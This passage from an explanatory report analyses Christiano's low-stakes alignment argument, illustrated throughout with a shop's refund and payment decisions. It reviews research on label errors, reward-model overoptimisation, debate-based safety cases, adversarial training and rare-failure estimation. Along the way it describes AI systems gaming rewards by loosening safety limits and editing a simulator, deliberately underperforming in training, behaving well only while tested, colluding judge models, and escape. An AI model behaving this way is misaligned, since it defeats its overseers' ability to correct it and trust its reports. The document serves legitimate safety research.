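If the right policy changes by a similar amount every month, P grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. The loss per decision then levels off. Suppose the shop adds a new kind of product every week, and each one costs $28,000 to learn, as the earbuds did. The shop makes 140,000 refund decisions a week, so it loses an average of 20 cents per decision for as long as it keeps adding products.

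This conclusion is weaker than the one Christiano's formula suggests, because the average keeps falling only if conditions become stable. The shop can still accept the weaker conclusion.

### Utilities that nobody can compute

Christiano's derivation assumes that developers can compute U[t](y) exactly, but he acknowledges that they can't. For example, whether refusing a refund was a mistake may depend on whether the customer would have come back in three years. He therefore requires the system to do as well as a well-behaved one only in subjective expectation (by the best estimate available when it acts), rather than for every possible course of events. He thinks this leaves the basic picture unchanged.

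In practice, it means training on an overseer's judgment of an action instead of its eventual results. If the shop waited three years to see which customers came back, k would be about 22 million and ρk about $2.2 billion. The head of customer service can give her opinion the same afternoon, which keeps k small, but the argument then depends on her opinion being right.

### How well retrained models follow a change

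Christiano wrote in 2021 that all the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory, and that he would change his mind if later evidence contradicted it. Work from 2025 and 2026 on changing data supports the general idea, but shows that the results depend on the details of the retraining.

It is difficult to choose how much past data to use. *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science* (2025) describes models for DIII-D, a nuclear fusion facility where conditions change with maintenance, wear and the course of the experiments. After each shot (one run of the machine), the researchers fine-tune their models on that shot and a buffer of earlier ones. A short buffer works better after an abrupt change and a long one when conditions drift slowly. DIII-D has both kinds of change, so the researchers combine models whose buffers range from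 one shot to 200, about a week of data.

The shop would have the same problem. If it stopped accepting opened packets on a Monday, a model trained on the past month's 3,000 labels would learn almost entirely from decisions made under the old rule for several days. A model trained only on Monday's 100 labels would learn the new rule faster but would have very few examples of unusual requests.

Baby, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning*, automate the choice of how much history to learn from. Their method works with any network and any online learning procedure. It runs several copies that learn from different lengths of history and picks among them as the data change. The number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so doubling the time adds a few copies at most. They prove that the method improves on the underlying procedure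 when the data shift. This guarantee is relative to that procedure, so if the procedure learns slowly, the improved version may still be slow.

Retraining on new cases can also damage old skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026) mentions a family of methods that update models step by step while trying to limit it. A model retrained mostly on earbuds for a week could get worse at shirts. Random sampling would reveal this, because most of the shop's 100 daily questions still concern clothes, but the resulting errors should be counted in the total.

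All this work concerns models that learn from data about the world. A model of an overseer has fewer labels to learn from, because each label takes a person's time. The right answer can also change whenever the overseer changes her mind.

### When the labels come from an overseer model

An overseer model can label every case at once. In the design by Buhl and colleagues, two copies of an AI system debate whether each answer or action is right, a model that simulates human judges decides which copy won, and the developers retrain on the results every k steps. If the shop used an overseer model to label refunds, it would have 1,000 labels on earbuds by the first evening, compared with about five from its human reviewers.

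This makes the system learn the overseer model's answers faster. If those answers are right, the shop stops losing money on earbuds within a day. If the overseer model makes the same mistake about opened packets, the system receives 1,000 wrong labels. Under Christiano's argument, the system doesn't have to generalise to new cases in advance, but the overseer model still does, because it judges earbuds before any person has.

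The five premises can also apply to the overseer model, which is a learner whose decisions are predictions and whose labels are fresh human answers. The relevant latency is the time it takes for a person's answer to change the overseer model and for the overseer model to then change the system. If reviewers take a week to reply, k for a mistake that both models share is at least 140,000 decisions, even if the shop retrains the system every night. At $100 a decision, that puts $14 million at risk instead of $2 million. Slow, careful review produces better labels, so the shop has to weigh that benefit against the larger potential loss.

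Christiano assumes a good objective and doesn't prove that an overseer model supplies one, so this argument doesn't show that the labels are good. Buhl and colleagues add a term to the regret formula for the mistakes a system still makes once it has learned its training game as well as it can. If it makes them in a share ε′ of cases, the regret is of order ρk√T + ρε′T.

The new term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, not its square root, because random label errors average out during training but errors in a consistent direction do not. With ρ at $10, k at 100 and ε′ at 1%, it adds $100,000 to the $1 million bound for a million decisions. At 100 million decisions, the two terms are equal, at $10 million each. At ten billion, slow learning accounts for $100 million and the remaining mistakes for $1 billion. Those mistakes add ten cents per decision however long training continues.

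## Errors that later training does not correct

In the bound from Buhl and colleagues, the mistakes that remain after training come partly from errors in the labels. The pattern of these errors determines which ones remain.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the head of customer service wants to refuse every return of opened earbuds, but one time in ten she is distracted and clicks the wrong button. Out of 1,000 labels, 100 will be wrong, give or take ten or twenty. Approvals have practically no chance of outnumbering refusals, so a model that learns her more common answer will refuse every pair and be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

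Now suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are for receipts forged well enough to fool her, and she approves them all. The model learns to approve receipts like these. Collecting ten times as many labels would not correct this, because they would include ten times as many approved forgeries. An error that recurs in the same direction on similar cases is called a *systematic error*.

Both sets of labels are 90% accurate. Training on a random labeling error shifts the model's parameters the wrong way, but correct labels on similar cases shift them back. The errors on forgeries persist because no correct labels offset them.

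An error that looks random to a person can still follow a pattern that a model can learn. If the head of customer service makes her mistakes after four in the afternoon, and the model is given the time of each request, it may learn to accept opened earbuds after four.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested the effect of random errors. A language model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human judges and compared pairs of answers, and much smaller models were trained to predict its choices. In a noisy version of the experiment, the judge sometimes chose the worse answer, most often when the two were close in quality. About a third of the 300,000 labels differed from the noise-free ones. Performance still improved with the number of labels in much the same pattern, although the results fit that pattern a little less closely. Aouad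 and colleagues suspect that more labels are needed for the errors to average out when labels are noisy.

In the bound ρk√T + ρε′T, systematic errors in the labels raise ε′. The two terms are equal when T = (k/ε′)², which is 100 million decisions in the earlier example. Halving ε′ makes this T four times larger. If the tighter bound for convex losses applies, the terms are equal at T = k/ε′², which is a million decisions in the same example. Beyond the point where the terms are equal, the remaining mistakes, measured by ε′, account for most of the bound.

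### A safety case that allows for mistakes

Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case for a deployment that can tolerate a few mistakes. Their system runs as two copies. One advises researchers and can influence the world only by persuasion, and the developers log and monitor its conversations. The other does research in the sealed datacentre, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. Both work only on AI research questions that don't involve value judgements, because Buhl and colleagues expect people to have fewer systematic biases on those questions.

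The developers train the system through debate. One copy, the prover, supports an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability. The design is meant to defeat arguments that contain a flaw neither copy has the computing power to find. Buhl and colleagues then make four claims:

1. **The system has learned to play the debate game well.** Neither copy could gain much by playing differently.
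2. **The game rewards correct answers.** A system that plays it well makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. **The error rate stays low during deployment.** Continued training on debates keeps the rate from rising past a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. **The deployment can tolerate that error rate.** A system that makes mistakes in a share ε of cases can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if a copy deliberately avoids good moves during training, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out and call it a major gap.

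The support for the second claim is a comparison between debate and an imaginary process that would follow every possible argument and counterargument and ask a judge about each. That process would be far too long to run. A debate follows only one path, but strong debaters choose it by anticipating the others, so its result is evidence of what the full process would conclude, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of who is better. Even a perfect imitation of the full process would be only as good as its judges.

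Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in the simulated judges' verdicts to "wash out" in training, so they need limits only on how far human judgement systematically departs from the truth and how far the simulation systematically departs from human judgement. At the refund desk, a forged receipt that fools the head of customer service causes the first kind of error, and a receipt from another shop that fools only the model causes the second.

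Trial debates could give evidence about the human part of the error. In mathematics, developers can compare people's verdicts with proven answers, but people who judge well there may judge badly on questions whose answers nobody can check. Developers can also look for known biases, but not for ones nobody has noticed. It is unclear how low the error has to be. A capable judge model might also deliberately misrepresent people's judgments, perhaps in collusion with the system it judges.

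Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people usually get wrong, which would turn some systematic errors into refusals to answer.

### How many bad actions it takes

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues consider three ways the datacentre copy could do serious harm: false research, malicious code in what it sends out, and escape. They work through only the first. In that case, the bad actions counted in Z, the number required for serious harm, would be ones such as faking data or misreporting an experiment.

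An extra check on the finished research paper helps raise Z. The developers train a version of the model to assess the paper, run several debates on whether its result is true, and use the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate independently had a 10% chance of missing a false result, three debates would all miss it one time in a thousand. But if the debates all miss the same errors, the second and third do not lower the 10% chance.

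Buhl and colleagues give no numbers for Z or for the error rate. Suppose that a run contains 1,000 actions, that 0.1% of actions are bad on average, and that Z is 5. The average run then contains one bad action. If errors are independent, the chance of five or more is

1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.4%.

If bad actions come in groups, the chance of reaching Z can be far higher. Suppose four runs in five contain no bad actions and the fifth contains exactly five. The average is still one per run, but now 20% of runs reach Z. This is the highest possible share, because more frequent groups of five would raise the average. The table shows how much the chance depends on each assumption.

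| Average error rate | Z | Chance per run, independent errors | Chance per run, worst coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 8% | 33% |
| 0.2% | 5 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.2% | 3 | 32% | 67% |

Errors can come in groups even if the system doesn't plan them. An agent that misreads the definition of a measurement at the start of a run will probably repeat the mistake in every experiment that uses that measurement. A system that does plan its errors could behave well in most runs and save its bad actions for one. Buhl and colleagues' worst-case assumption about errors covers this possibility.

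Even the most favourable figure in the table is too high for a system that runs all the time. With two 12-hour runs a day and a 0.4% chance per run, the system would reach Z about every four and a half months on average and have about a 7% chance of avoiding it for a year.

A limit on errors in every run would be much stronger than a limit on the average. If no run of 1,000 actions could contain more than one bad action, the system could never reach a Z of 5. Buhl and colleagues propose calculating the number of bad actions from probability distributions over the error rate, to account for uncertainty about that rate. But a calculation that treats actions as independent would still understate the risk. Buhl and colleagues also warn that online training could make the system more capable during deployment, so it would need fewer actions to do the same harm.

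### Training against the overseer model's mistakes

Training a system on an overseer model's scores can raise the overseer model's error rate, which this report has so far treated as fixed. The system learns to produce whatever earns high scores, including outputs that the overseer model overrates.

Suppose the shop's overseer model scores replies to customers, and each score is the reply's true quality plus a random error. If quality and error vary equally and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a reply that scores four points above average is expected to be only two points better than the average reply. Picking the highest-scoring reply therefore partly selects for errors that raise the score, which makes the gain in quality smaller but doesn't reverse it.

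The gain can reverse when training pushes the system beyond the cases the overseer model learned from. If the best replies in those cases were also the longer ones, the overseer model may have learned to score longer replies higher. The system then writes longer and longer replies, and after some point customers like them less while the scores keep rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of error in language models. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" model as the judge. They trained smaller models to predict its preferences from up to 90,000 comparisons, then optimised answers against those predictions. The predicted score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

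One method they used, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Its gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence). The constants α and β depend on the overseer model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000.

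Gao and colleagues also estimated how much regular retraining of the overseer model would help. For reinforcement learning, their formula for the gold score is R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. If developers cover the same distance in r rounds, with a newly trained overseer model each time, the gold score rises by βd log r. Going from 4 rounds to 16 therefore adds only as much as going from 1 to 4. Retraining reduces the loss from going beyond familiar cases, but it doesn't recover the part of α lost to random errors. Gao and colleagues derived this estimate under simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

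In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with a simulated judge and fairly small models. In each round they collected preferences on the system's latest answers, retrained the overseer model and then trained the system against it. The gap between predicted and true scores narrowed from round to round. With enough training, the true score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. Gains became small after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every method.

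Wolf and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on the training data and on which version of the system each round started from. Training the overseer model on all the preferences collected so far, rather than on the latest round alone, worked best. Restarting the system from its original version in every round was safest. When they instead continued from the latest version, the system over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover in the third or fourth.

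This is a problem for Christiano's argument, which relies on a system moving back towards good behaviour when it is retrained on its mistakes. In these experiments, new labels improved the overseer model, but the system that had learned to exploit the old overseer model was hard to repair. A developer can keep the original version of the system and start again from it, but this loses whatever useful things the system has learned since.

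Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gain from training grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the system may move, measured as KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation brings no more gain and may do harm. When the number of comparisons limits the gain, doubling the gain would require raising M to the fourth power, for instance from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

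Aouad and colleagues' experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this pattern closely. But their theory covers labels chosen in advance. A developer who collects labels on the system's newest behaviour may learn more from each label, a case they leave to future work.

A developer can't avoid the problem just by leaving out the separate overseer model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a similar decline when developers train the system directly on preferences.

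*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines extremely capable agents with fixed objectives. In one example, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Each change improves the measured result, but a catastrophic blackout eventually becomes a serious risk.

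They prove that, under certain conditions, an objective safe enough for such an agent must contain a huge amount of information about what people want. The designer can't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the objective has to rank enough acceptable outcomes that at least one is reachable. If the chance of reaching any particular outcome is at most p, the required information grows in proportion to 1/p. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement stays impractical, but real preferences may generalise better than either version assumes.

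Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers objectives that score outcomes, whereas the head of customer service judges the refund itself when she sees it. The theorem may therefore not apply to an overseer model that scores actions directly, although they say their results apply to any objective that industrial AI development now produces. They also prove that a suitable objective containing very little information can help if developers limit how hard the agent optimises it. They suggest learning people's preferences continuously as one possible remedy, and retraining the overseer model on fresh human answers is a version of this.

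### A remark the person would sometimes make

An overseer model can also do harm when each of its predictions is reasonable. Yudkowsky (2015) described such a case on Arbital while discussing Christiano's proposal. In his example, a person would make some important remark in at least 1 round out of 100. The most likely prediction in each round is that she won't make it, so a system that always follows the most likely prediction leaves the remark out of all 100 rounds. He supposes that this omission would be catastrophic.

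The head of customer service at the shop might ask, about once in 100 refunds, why so many returns come from the same few addresses. Asking once would be enough to expose a gang of fraudsters. If she has a 1% chance of asking at each refund, the chance that she never asks is about 37% over 100 refunds and 0.004% over 1,000. A model that always gives her most likely response would match her 99% of the time but never ask.

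Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that after 99 silent rounds the person would almost certainly speak up, so predicting silence in round 100 would be a serious error. He agreed, but thought a system that only partly understood human behaviour might well make that error. There may also be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million rounds.

His other example is a person who checks a plan in ten ways and has a 30% chance of spotting a flaw with each. She will most likely miss it on any single check, so the model predicts ten misses. But if the checks are independent, she would catch the flaw 97% of the time. Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely, because people who miss a flaw one way tend to miss it the other ways too.

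One remedy is to draw the answer at random from the model's predicted probabilities. A model that gives the remark a 1% chance will then make it about once in 100 rounds. An approval gate that worked this way would occasionally stop an action that the overseer would probably approve. The developers also have to check that the probabilities are accurate, because measuring how often the most likely answer was right doesn't show whether a 1% estimate was correct.

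Drawing cases at random doesn't restore the person's memory of earlier ones. She might ask about the addresses because she has seen the previous 50 refunds, but a reviewer who gets one random case in 200 hasn't seen them. Yudkowsky says the scheme requires people to behave the same way when they haven't seen the earlier rounds. If they don't, even the fresh human answers lack the question about the addresses, and training on them reproduces the omission. Sending the reviewer the recent history with each case would help, but she would have more to read.

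### Harm in small pieces

Christiano warned that a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" even if every decision is low-stakes. Suppose an AI system edits one clause of the shop's customer terms each day, and each edit makes the terms slightly less fair and drives away 0.1% of the remaining customers. Each day, the overseer compares the new terms with the previous day's and sees nothing wrong. After 1,000 days, the shop has lost 63% of its customers.

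In principle, Christiano's derivation accounts for this, because it adds up the losses from every decision. With a perfect measure of utility, each edit would show a small loss, and training would discourage all 1,000. But the overseer labels each edit acceptable, so training discourages none of them. More labels won't help, because the overseer errs in the same direction each time.

In such a case, the overseer might notice the harm only by looking at many decisions together. OpenAI discussed judging sequences of actions rather than single actions in a July 2026 post about long-horizon models, which work on tasks with many steps. Buhl and colleagues describe the same problem with research papers that contain only true statements but mislead overall. A debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims might not catch this. Debating each action taken while preparing the paper helps somewhat,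 but they say other methods may be needed for errors that are harmful only in combination.

If the shop waits to judge a month of decisions together, the latency is a month, and the potential loss before retraining grows with it. The shop can avoid some of this delay by judging each edit on the day and also comparing the new terms with the version from a year ago. That comparison would expose the unfair terms, but the overseer still has to recognise them as unfair. In Christiano's example, people don't understand what the small steps are doing, so comparing versions over a longer period may not be enough.

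### Whether the low-stakes problem is mostly solved

A later commenter on Christiano's post argues that AI developers can already consider the low-stakes problem solved. The commenter doesn't expect a formal proof, because of edge cases, but thinks existing techniques are good enough. They also consider outer alignment mostly solved, and think the remaining danger comes mainly from systems that hide their aims and then act abruptly and irreversibly.

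The experiments support part of this claim. Random labelling errors do little lasting damage, and repeated retraining narrowed the gap between predicted and true scores. The claim is plausible for refunds. The head of customer service can usually tell a good decision from a bad one, and if each remaining mistake costs ten cents, the shop can decide whether the saving in labour is worth it.

There is much less evidence for work that people can't easily judge. Gao, Wolf and Aouad, each with colleagues, used models as judges, so they measured how well an overseer model predicts its judge and how badly a system exploits the difference. The judge's own preferences defined the right answer, so the labels could contain random noise but no systematic error. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since real labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want.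 These experiments therefore can't estimate the systematic human error in ε′. Buhl and colleagues, whose system would do research that people struggle to check, have no figure for it either.

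## Why one error on an unfamiliar action is different

Suppose the shop now uses its overseer model to approve supplier payments as well as refunds. An email arrives asking the shop to send the usual $2 million to a new bank account. The email is forged, but the model approves the payment, and the loss bankrupts the shop.

The model had little chance to learn to refuse such requests, because companies rarely change where they send millions of dollars. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that ordinary training doesn't correct failures that never come up in it. Dangerous actions aren't always rare, though. A hospital pharmacy handles potentially lethal doses every day, so an overseer model there would have plenty of relevant examples.

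Developers can also measure accuracy only on the cases they have, so a perfect record on payments to the usual accounts is little evidence about payments to new ones. Finally, correction comes after the harm, and here ρ is the value of the whole shop. Buhl and colleagues accept that two of the four claims in their safety case fail in a high-stakes setting. Developers can no longer rely on continued training to keep the error rate low, and the errors that remain are too harmful to tolerate.

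### What a clean record proves

If a model fails at rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Observing n trials without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developers need three million trials without a failure. At an hour per trial, checking them would take one full-time reviewer about 1,500 years. If a single trial failed, the developers could show only that the rate is below about 1.6 in a million.

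Small risks also build up over many actions. If action i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n actions is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each action is 99.99% safe, the chance of getting through 10,000 of them without a catastrophe is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that to 99% would require a failure rate of about one in a million per action, and confirming that rate would take about three million trials without a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation: a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produces one harmful answer a day on average.

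An average also doesn't show whether the risk is concentrated in a few actions. If 9,999 actions are perfectly safe and the last one is certain to cause a catastrophe, the actions are 99.99% safe on average, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is zero.

The 3/n rule applies only if the trials come from the same mix of cases that the model will be used on later. Suppose one supplier payment in 10,000 goes to a changed account. Three million random payments include about 300 of these, and a clean record on 300 cases still allows a failure rate of 1% on such payments. If the shop collected its three million trials before fraudsters began forging supplier emails, the record gives no evidence about forgeries.

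### Would a capable system avoid catastrophes anyway?

One objection is that a fairly capable and cooperative system would know enough to avoid catastrophes, even if it made many smaller mistakes. Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz, makes a version of this argument in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The catastrophes that most worry him and his colleagues take great skill to cause. One example is breaking into the datacentre that runs an AI system and sending its operators false data. A system is unlikely to do this by accident, and with the right incentives it should find such catastrophes easy to avoid, because it only has to refrain from causing them.

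This argument applies better to the system that acts than to the overseer model that checks it. An agent can avoid breaking into a datacentre by doing nothing, but an overseer has to recognise harm in what someone else proposes. The shop's model needed no skill to approve the forged email, because it only had to miss the forgery. An agent can also cause some catastrophes with little skill, for example by deleting a company's only archive with one command.

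The objection also assumes that the system is cooperative, and good behaviour in training may not establish that. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a system that behaves well while it suspects a test and intends to cause harm later. Such a system could also act harmfully at random, with a small fixed probability. If that probability were one in a million per decision, a training run of 100,000 decisions would contain no harmful actions about 90% of the time, but a system making ten million decisions a day would act harmfully about ten times daily.

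The other objection is that severe errors may be the easiest for people to catch. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that people make fewer errors as the consequences get worse, so that only trivial mistakes remain, though they are far from confident. The head of customer service might overlook a $3 overpayment, but she would question a $2 million refund for a shirt.

She might still approve the forged supplier email, because it looks just like an honest one. The harm depends on who owns the account, which the email doesn't reveal. The severity of a harm helps a reviewer only if she can see it in what she is shown. Even when she would spot the problem, the overseer model still has to predict that she would. In an experiment described below, a model trained on people's answers missed a case that any person would have caught.

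### Labelling invented catastrophes

Developers can try to train a system on disasters before any happen. In Christiano's 2016 model of catastrophes, the judge who reviews a system's episodes can also review invented ones, so training can begin before the system has done anything real. The system can't consult the judge while it is operating, unlike a learner that may ask a mentor for help. Christiano's procedure runs before each real episode:

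1. Search all possible situations, running the system on each one and recording what it does.
2. If the judge calls any record catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.

Ordinary rewards in the model run from 0 to 1, so a catastrophe scores worse than any other outcome. If the search finds nothing, the system goes ahead with the real episode.

Christiano notes that it is easy to show this process finishes if the system is a competent learner. The number of catastrophes it must learn from is at most the time needed to learn the best policy that never causes one, plus the number of episodes. This requires that a policy exists that is never catastrophic, whatever happens, which is one reason for the judge to assess the system's decisions and not just the outcomes.

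The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of details. If a payment request had only 100 details, each with two possible values, there would be about 10³⁰ possible requests. A computer checking a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years, and someone would also have to judge each one.

Christiano's practical substitute is *adversarial training*. A second model, the adversary, invents situations and earns a reward whenever the system behaves catastrophically in one. The system trains on each catastrophe, and the process repeats. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the system proceeds to the real episode. The hope is that if the adversary can't make the system behave catastrophically, the system won't do so in the real world either. Christiano saw serious problems with this and didn't expect it to work on its own.

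The judge may also be unable to recognise what the adversary finds. A person can judge a weak system, but a powerful one might do catastrophic things that look harmless. Christiano wanted people and AI systems to judge as a team more competent than the system in training. For the shop, that team might be an accountant using software that checks who owns a bank account.

Concentrating on situations that seem dangerous can also shorten the search. *Online Learning 2*, a post setting out an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor, analyses a learner that chooses among several policies. During a practice phase, where catastrophes are only simulated, the learner draws cases from a guess about which ones are risky. The guess needs a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives each truly dangerous kind of case at least a known fraction of its real share. The number of practice cases the learner needs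 then depends on how good the guess is, not on how rare catastrophes are.

For example, the shop could fill half of its invented requests with changes of bank account. Testing 300 such changes would then take only 600 requests, compared with three million random payments. But 300 clean trials would still allow a failure rate of 1% on these changes, and the shop would learn nothing about a kind of fraud it hadn't thought of. According to the post, a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and every case may be very difficult to find. The method also assumes that failures during practice have no effects outside it, which would not hold if the system could escape its simulation.

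### The injury classifier

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues tested adversarial training on a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was never supposed to introduce an injury to a character. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether people would label a new sentence as injurious, and used it to block the ones it flagged. In this report's terms, the classifier was an overseer model acting as a gate.

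The researchers trained their first classifier on about 166,000 labelled story snippets, mostly based on fan fiction. Contractors then wrote examples that fooled it, and the researchers trained new classifiers on these examples, automatic paraphrases of them, and further examples that contractors found with the help of software.

The researchers set the gate to block any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. This also blocked around a quarter of the harmless snippets, but human raters judged the remaining stories about as good as unfiltered ones. False alarms do little harm here because a story generator can easily write another sentence, but a shop that blocked a quarter of its honest payments would soon lose its suppliers.

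To measure reliability, contractors labelled 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original classifier missed two of them, and the three later versions missed three, two and two. The *miss rate*, the share of harmful cases that a gate lets through, was about 0.1% with or without adversarial training. Two misses are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even this very expensive test could not have detected a moderate improvement.

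Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors using the software took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure in the final version, up from 13 minutes in the first. Without the software, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. One researcher, who didn't know which classifier each example had fooled, rated samples of ten and found the later failures somewhat less severe.

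Ziegler's post that September was much less favourable. He wrote that the project fell well short of its aim of building a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell. The tone of the team's first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training hadn't lowered the failure rate on random samples, and severe failures remained. In about 40 minutes with the software, a colleague found a passage that plainly describes a character's sudden, gruesome death. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the gate.

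People would have caught this error immediately, but the model that predicted their answers missed it. This is evidence against the hope that severe errors are the easiest to catch.

dmz also reports that the classifier had hardly learned from the contractors' examples. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it rated more than 99% of one set of them as harmless, although people had labelled most examples of that kind as injurious. The contractors' examples were also mostly borderline, because their instructions rewarded them for the lowest possible score and not for the worst injury. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the contractors' examples, which would not help with other failures.

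He did not consider the result a fair test of adversarial training. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters (adjustable settings), and the researchers could have retrained it more often and on worse failures. A model could also fail the task just by misunderstanding a sentence, so a larger model would have done better without being better aligned. Redwood ended the project and moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check.

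A commenter on the post found that GPT-3, a much larger model, also misjudged the death scene when asked directly, but usually recognised the violence when it first went through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that a new model would naturally get this example right, because the team had searched for failures in a different model. He said the relevant question was how hard it would be to find a failure in the new one.

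Newer models can also have failures that a short test misses. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0% for Llama and 17.9% for Olmo. An automatic judge decided what counted as harmful, so its rare mistakes may explain part of the increase. The results also don't show how models much larger than these would behave.

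### Estimating failures too rare to see

Developers who can't run three million trials may still be able to estimate a small failure rate from indirect evidence. One method, *importance sampling*, makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate for the increase. Angell and colleagues build a deliberately unsafe version of a model, collect its answers, and weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe version.

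Suppose the unsafe version answers a request harmfully 10% of the time, and each of those harmful answers is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model. Out of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. If we took 500 answers from the original model instead, we would see no failures about 95% of the time.

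Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They also found that innocent rewordings could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. A test of one forged supplier email could therefore be a poor guide to the same email in different words.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how risk grows with the number of queries. They first estimate the probability that each query in a small test set produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the risk comes from the few highest. As the number of queries n increases, the highest probability, Q, tends to rise along a predictable curve, with −log Q shrinking as a power of n. They fit this curve to the ten riskiest test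 queries and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose that the riskiest query in a typical hundred has a one-in-10⁶ chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one-in-10⁵ chance. The exponent has fallen by a sixth, from 6 to 5. If the curve holds, it falls by another sixth with each tenfold increase in queries, to about 4.2 at 10,000 queries and 3.5 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing a failure, although none of the thousand tested came close to that.

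Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether a risk is closer to one in a thousand or one in a billion, but a tenfold error may matter a great deal to a developer who can't accept one failure.

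They tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set and assumed that later queries would be of the same kind as earlier ones. They suggest that extrapolating to billions of queries would mean extending the curve only a little further, but nobody has the data to check this. They acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one, by analysing the calculations inside a network. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only when 20 internal measurements are all unusually high, and each is that high for one input in 100. If the measurements are independent, the chance that all 20 are high is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small for random testing to find such an input. But if the same feature of the input raises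 all 20, the chance could be as high as one in 100, so the estimate depends on understanding how the network produces the measurements.

So far, searching for dangerous inputs has worked better than extrapolating from a model's internal values. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared the two approaches on small language models. Importance sampling, which searches for such inputs, beat the extrapolation methods, and both beat random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, identifies a likely source of bias in one of the extrapolation methods. That method splits each internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which they may not be.

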